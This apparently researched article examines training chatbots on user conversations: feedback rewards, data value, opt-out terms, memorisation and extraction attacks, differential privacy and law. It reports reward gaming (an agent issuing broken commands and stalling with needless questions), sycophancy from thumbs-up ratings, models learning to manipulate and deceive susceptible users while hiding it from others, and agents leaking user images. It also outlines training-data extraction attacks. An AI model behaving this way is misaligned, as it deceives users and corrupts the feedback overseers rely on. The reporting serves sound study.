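Users' acceptance of suggestions is an imperfect target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for its coding assistant, Copilot, and that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted code people keep.

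Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks, with a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept its edits 2.3% more often and sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The agent also learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken commands and by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

### When users reward the wrong thing

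OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Implicit feedback could also push a model towards flattery, because people who like agreeable answers will probably complain less and stay longer.

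In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a drug habit. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful behaviour, a model could learn to identify them and behave normally with everyone else, which would make the problem hard to spot in an average score. Extra safety training and filtering by another model helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what this training method can produce but does not measure how often it happens in real products.

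Ordinary politeness can also mislead a model. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 trials in which a small model attempted tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. In a simulated online shop, the model initially scored 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged itself, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14.

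Kongsilp then tried a separate program to read the shopper's reaction. One version counted remarks like "thank you so much for trying" as praise, and three of its five trials collapsed after the first night. A stricter version, which required a clear verdict, kept four of five trials at 53 to 60 for two weeks. But it accepted only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The models were tiny and mostly learned to complete a purchase, so the timing of the decline may not carry over to larger systems.

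### Is interaction data worth more than web text?

Supporters of interaction data argue that it is more useful per token than web text because it shows real tasks and what went wrong with them. In post-training, small amounts are effective. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved a finished model on several tests using about 50,000 exchanges, perhaps 15 million user-side tokens at WildChat's average length. Few people would expect the same from 15 million tokens of web pages, but developers don't usually use web pages for post-training, so paid annotation is a fairer comparison. The result from Peng and colleagues is encouraging on that comparison. The claim remains untested for pretraining.

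User conversations are noisy, as the effects of filtering and of 572 bad labels show, and sceptics add that they are repetitive. The noise looks manageable for a company with enough logs. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a curated set that kept only about 3% of WildChat. Even at the low estimate for mid-2025, the same share of ChatGPT's conversations would be about 2 trillion tokens a year, far more than any of these experiments used. Variety also seems to matter more than volume. Jin and colleagues got better results from many users than from the same amount of data from a few, and so did Peng and colleagues.

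The objection that users can only teach what they know is harder to answer. Kongsilp tested it with simulated customers who asked an agent to change bookings and orders but couldn't see the company's database. They often thanked the agent sincerely after it failed. The program classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the examples it accepted as lessons were still failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the rate, to 13%, so bad feedback wasn't the only cause.

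Jin and colleagues' method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, which seems to be a counterexample. However, the users were simulated, and they pointed to mistakes that human annotators had already found. A real student who can't solve a problem often won't know which step is wrong. A programmer can at least run the code, so feedback on coding is probably more reliable than feedback on medical or legal advice.

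None of these experiments tested Epoch's suggestion that users' messages could be a source of new knowledge. They mainly measured style, instruction-following and problem-solving. The closest to a test of knowledge was MMLU-Pro, on which Qwen3-8B's score rose by less than a point after Kleine Buening and colleagues trained it on real conversations.

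## Which conversations may a company train on?

The large chatbot companies' terms let them train on most consumer conversations unless the user changes a setting. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok as using conversations by default, each with its own opt-out. Meta's rules vary by country.

### Consumer chats and business traffic

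OpenAI turns training on by default for personal accounts on its Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. By default, it does not train on data from its business, education and healthcare plans or on text sent through the API, though API customers can opt in. Anthropic likewise applies its training setting only to consumer accounts, and Google has separate terms for work and school accounts.

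| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumer chats | Unless the user opts out | While the user allows it | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Storage with training on | Until the user deletes the chat | Up to 5 years in training pipelines | 18 months by default, 3 years for chats that human reviewers have read |
| Storage with training off | Until the user deletes the chat | 30-day retention period | 72 hours for new chats |
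| Effect of opting out on earlier chats | None promised | No use in future training | None promised, but the user can delete them |
| Never used while private | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |

Meta may train on messages that people share with its AI features, according to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025). A private message can therefore become training data if someone in the chat shares it with the assistant. People in the EU can object, and an online copy of Meta's objection form covers both public posts and conversations with its AI features.

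### What an opt-out leaves in place

An opt-out applies mainly going forward. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises only that new conversations will stay out of training. Anthropic also stops using earlier chats, but its *How long do you store my data?* makes an exception for training runs already in progress and models already trained. No company can simply delete a conversation from a finished model, because training spreads its influence across billions of parameters, so the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without it.

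Deletion also has limits. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company removes a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already separated the chat from the user's account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. When the court in The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, the company said the order did not change its training rules.

Companies may still use some conversations after a user opts out. If the user rates a ChatGPT answer with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. When someone sends feedback, Google may use the previous 24 hours of chats, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Developers often want these conversations most because they include the user's judgment of the answer. OpenAI may also use sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work. Anthropic may train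 safety models on chats that its systems flag, as its *Is my data used for model training?* explains. Google's activity settings don't stop the company from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

None of the six companies appears to have published the share of users who opt out, or how much text their choices remove. The permitted share, *p* in the earlier formula, is therefore unknown. The business exclusion barely affects it, because the count of ChatGPT messages already left out business accounts. What matters is how many consumers switch training off, use temporary chats or delete their history, and how much those people write. If 10% of users opted out and each wrote three times as much as everyone else, the company would lose a quarter of its text. (Those numbers are invented, but heavy users do have more reason to look for the setting.)

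### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic generally did not train Claude on consumer chats before it published *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* on 28 August 2025. The new terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions from those accounts. Existing users had until 28 September to choose whether to allow training, which Anthropic later extended to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. For users who agreed, Anthropic increased data retention from 30 days to five years. The change applied only to new chats and old ones that users resumed.

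Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. In *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the law firm Goldfarb told clients that training would happen by default and that users "must actively opt out". The pop-up's design supports Goldfarb's reading. It had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller training switch already set to on, according to *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). The market research company EMARKETER objected that this put the burden on users, who might accept without noticing the five-year retention.

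The companies argue that everyone benefits. Anthropic said the data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning and make its safety filters less likely to flag harmless conversations. OpenAI similarly argues that the data improves accuracy and safety. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that more data tends to make these tools more useful but argues in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to refuse.

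Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that outsiders know very little about what companies remove from conversations before training. An opt-out doesn't address this complaint. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by King and colleagues, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on chats by default, some appeared to keep them indefinitely, and four appeared to train on children's chats. The study could show only what the policies allowed, because outsiders can't see what the companies actually do.

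The post-training experiments support the companies' claim that chats are useful, but they weaken the case for collecting them by default. Kleine Buening and colleagues improved a model with 14,000 selected conversations, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could surely find enough volunteers to supply many times that number. It would have to recruit widely, because volunteers may differ from other users. Pretraining needs a large volume of text, and a company would probably lose far more of it by asking people to opt in.

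### How a private message could leak

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and they paste in text about other people. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) reports personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in WildChat. Users making these requests may not realize they are disclosing anything. Someone who pastes in a family email thread also shares information about relatives who never saw the chatbot's privacy settings.

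A model trained on this text may memorise some passages closely enough to reproduce them. General knowledge of English helps it predict most sentences, but it can predict a phone number well only by storing the digits. Larger models memorise more, and repeating a passage in the training data also increases memorisation.

An attacker can extract training text by making the model generate a great deal of text and looking for passages to which it assigns unusually high probability. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" endlessly, until it stopped and began to output training text. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. They confirmed the passages by matching them with public web data, so the attack showed that a commercial chatbot could leak its training text, but not that it leaked users' chats.

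*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on conversations. The researchers studied language models fine-tuned for narrow jobs such as booking restaurants. These bots convert a conversation into a short record, called a dialogue state, which lists details such as the restaurant, the time and the customer's phone number. The researchers tried to recover records from the training data without seeing the conversations behind them.

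Their attack first made the bot generate many candidate records, with its word choices restricted to the kinds of detail the service handles. A scoring method then ranked the candidates by how likely they were to come from the training data. The scoring corrected for the high probability the model gives generic phrases, which would otherwise have ranked highest. The team removed duplicates and checked the top 100 against the real records.

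| What the attacker supplied | Best precision, single details | Best precision, whole records |
|---|---|---|
| No part of the record | 67% | 26% |
| Part of a real record | 100% | over 70% |

Precision here is the share of the attacker's top-ranked guesses that were in the training data. It doesn't measure how much of the training data an attacker could recover, although the team extracted hundreds to thousands of records in all. The higher figures apply only when the attacker already knows part of the record.

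The success rates don't apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude. The attack needs the probability of each possible next word, which the ordinary chat apps don't show, and it exploits a fixed record format that open conversation lacks. In a large general model's training data, any one conversation is also mixed with trillions of other tokens.

General models are more exposed than task bots, however. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can extract users' own words from a task bot, because it is never trained to produce them. The same reasoning suggests that the risk in a general model depends on how the company uses its logs. Pretraining on whole conversations would train the model to predict users' messages, as Naous and colleagues did on purpose with UserLM. Training only on the chatbot's replies would expose less, but some replies repeat much of what the user wrote, such as an edited version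 of a medical letter.

Conversations can also leak without a model memorising them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that the images came from users who had not opted out of training. The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in part of its training. A company that collects chats for training therefore has to secure the stored copies as well as the finished model.

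### Removing names and adding noise

Companies try to reduce the risk by de-identifying text before they train on it. OpenAI strips out metadata, names and contact information, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that some identifying details might survive. A user who mentions being the only midwife on a small island is identifiable without a name. Stricter filters would catch more of these details but would also delete harmless ones that make a conversation coherent.

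Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, differ by one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less any single record can change the outcome. Developers limit how far each record can move the model's parameters at every training step, then add random noise to hide the record's remaining influence. A model trained this way can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of conversations, but it is less likely to store a detail that appears in only one.

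The noise added for differential privacy makes a model perform worse. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee also covers each sequence rather than each person. For someone whose chats fill ten sequences, ε rises to 20, which gives no useful protection because e²⁰ is about 485 million. A chatbot company would need to limit each user's total influence, which would take more noise or more users.

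### Consent, legitimate interests and changed terms

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data. One is consent, which companies must let people withdraw. Another is "legitimate interests", which doesn't require permission but gives people a right to object. Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with Gemini chats, and on consent for audio and live recordings.

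Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains when AI developers can rely on "legitimate interests" as their legal basis under the GDPR. A developer must have a lawful and specific purpose, need the personal data to achieve it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. The last test depends partly on what people reasonably expect. A chatbot user who has seen a clear notice may expect their conversations to be used for training, but relatives whose emails they paste into the chat won't. The rules for health data are stricter, and the GDPR generally forbids using it without explicit consent or another specific exception.

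The extraction research also matters under the opinion, because a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining that data from it is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or ordinary questions. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model is not anonymous, using it may be unlawful too.

Italy's regulator challenged OpenAI's position before the opinion was issued. It briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, so the decision shows what a regulator objects to but is weaker evidence of what European courts will accept.

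The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It warned in February 2024 that a company may break the law if it quietly rewrites its terms to allow AI training on data it has already collected. Anthropic's decision to leave dormant chats out of its 2025 change is consistent with that warning. Penalties can include deleting the model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company that had allegedly misled its users, delete algorithms it had developed with their photos.

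Companies also risk private lawsuits. In 2025, PolitiFact described a California lawsuit that accused Google of giving Gemini access to people's emails and private messages by default, in breach of a 1967 state law against wiretapping. The lawsuit concerned access rather than training, but it depended on the same kind of change to a default setting.

### Text that users cannot license

A user who accepts a chatbot's terms lets the company use what they submit, but only to the extent that the user holds the rights to it. An employer usually owns the reports its staff write and may treat them as trade secrets, so an employee who pastes one into a personal account can't license it for training. Nor can a newspaper subscriber license an article they paste in. Google tells Gemini users to upload only content they have rights to, which may shift some of the blame to the user but doesn't give Google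 the missing rights.

The company would then need another legal ground for copying the text. In the United States this would probably be fair use, an exception to copyright. Two federal judges in California accepted that defence for training on books in June 2025, although one held that it did not cover building a permanent library of pirated copies. Fair use is not a defence to trade secret or privacy claims.

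This matters for how much data is available because pasted documents may account for most of the tokens in users' messages. A developer can recognise a pasted web article by comparing it with web data it already has, but usually can't tell from the chat log who owns an unpublished report.

### Why each company has only its own logs

Chatbot companies don't pool their conversations. Anthropic and Google both say they don't sell users' data, and sharing logs with a rival would give away a commercial advantage and create a new privacy problem. The logs are split further because many people use a model through another company's app. OpenAI doesn't train on API traffic by default, but the app's maker may keep the conversations and use them under its own terms, as Cursor does with programmers' reactions to its suggestions.

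Users can move some text across these boundaries themselves. Gemini accepts chat histories exported from other AI services, and Google may train on them as it does on Gemini chats. An imported history includes the other chatbot's replies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have long barred customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. Those terms bind the person who agreed to them, but their effect on a company that receives the text from that person is less clear.

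Anyone can use the public collections. Zhao and colleagues released WildChat under an open licence that allows commercial use with attribution, but the licence doesn't cover the rights to articles or documents that users pasted in. The later, larger release of WildChat contains only about as many user messages as ChatGPT received every seven minutes in mid-2025.
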